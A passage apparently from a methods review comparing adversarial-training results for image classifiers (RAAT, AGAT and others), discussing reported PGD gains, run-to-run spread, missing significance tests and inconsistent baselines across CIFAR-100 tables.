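| Wang and colleagues: RAAT over Cons-AT | 0.05 (PGD-10) | 0.28 | +0.23 | 3 | ± values | best PGD-10 |
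| Asante and colleagues: AGAT over PGD-AT | 4.89 (PGD-50) | not reported | +3.48 | 3 | standard deviation | not stated |

The two papers that report repeated runs, RAAT and AGAT, have the smallest and largest PGD gains in the table, at 0.05 and 4.89 points. The spread across runs helps show that RAAT's gain could easily be noise, but it doesn't reveal that AGAT's gain is over a low baseline. You and Lee report no spread, but their results on several datasets make a stronger case than either of those comparisons.

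None of the four tables gives the number of discordant images. Readers could run McNemar's test themselves if the papers listed, for each test image, whether each model classified it correctly under each attack.

Comparable tables are hard to find. Wang and colleagues compared their method, RAAT, with nine earlier ones on CIFAR-100, partly because most of the papers on those methods had no Tiny ImageNet results. They took the earlier methods' results from publications instead of retraining them. RAAT had the highest mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, half a point ahead of a method called MAIL. In another of their tables, which uses a slightly different 18-layer network, MAIL's mean is 31.60 instead of 41.59, almost ten points lower.
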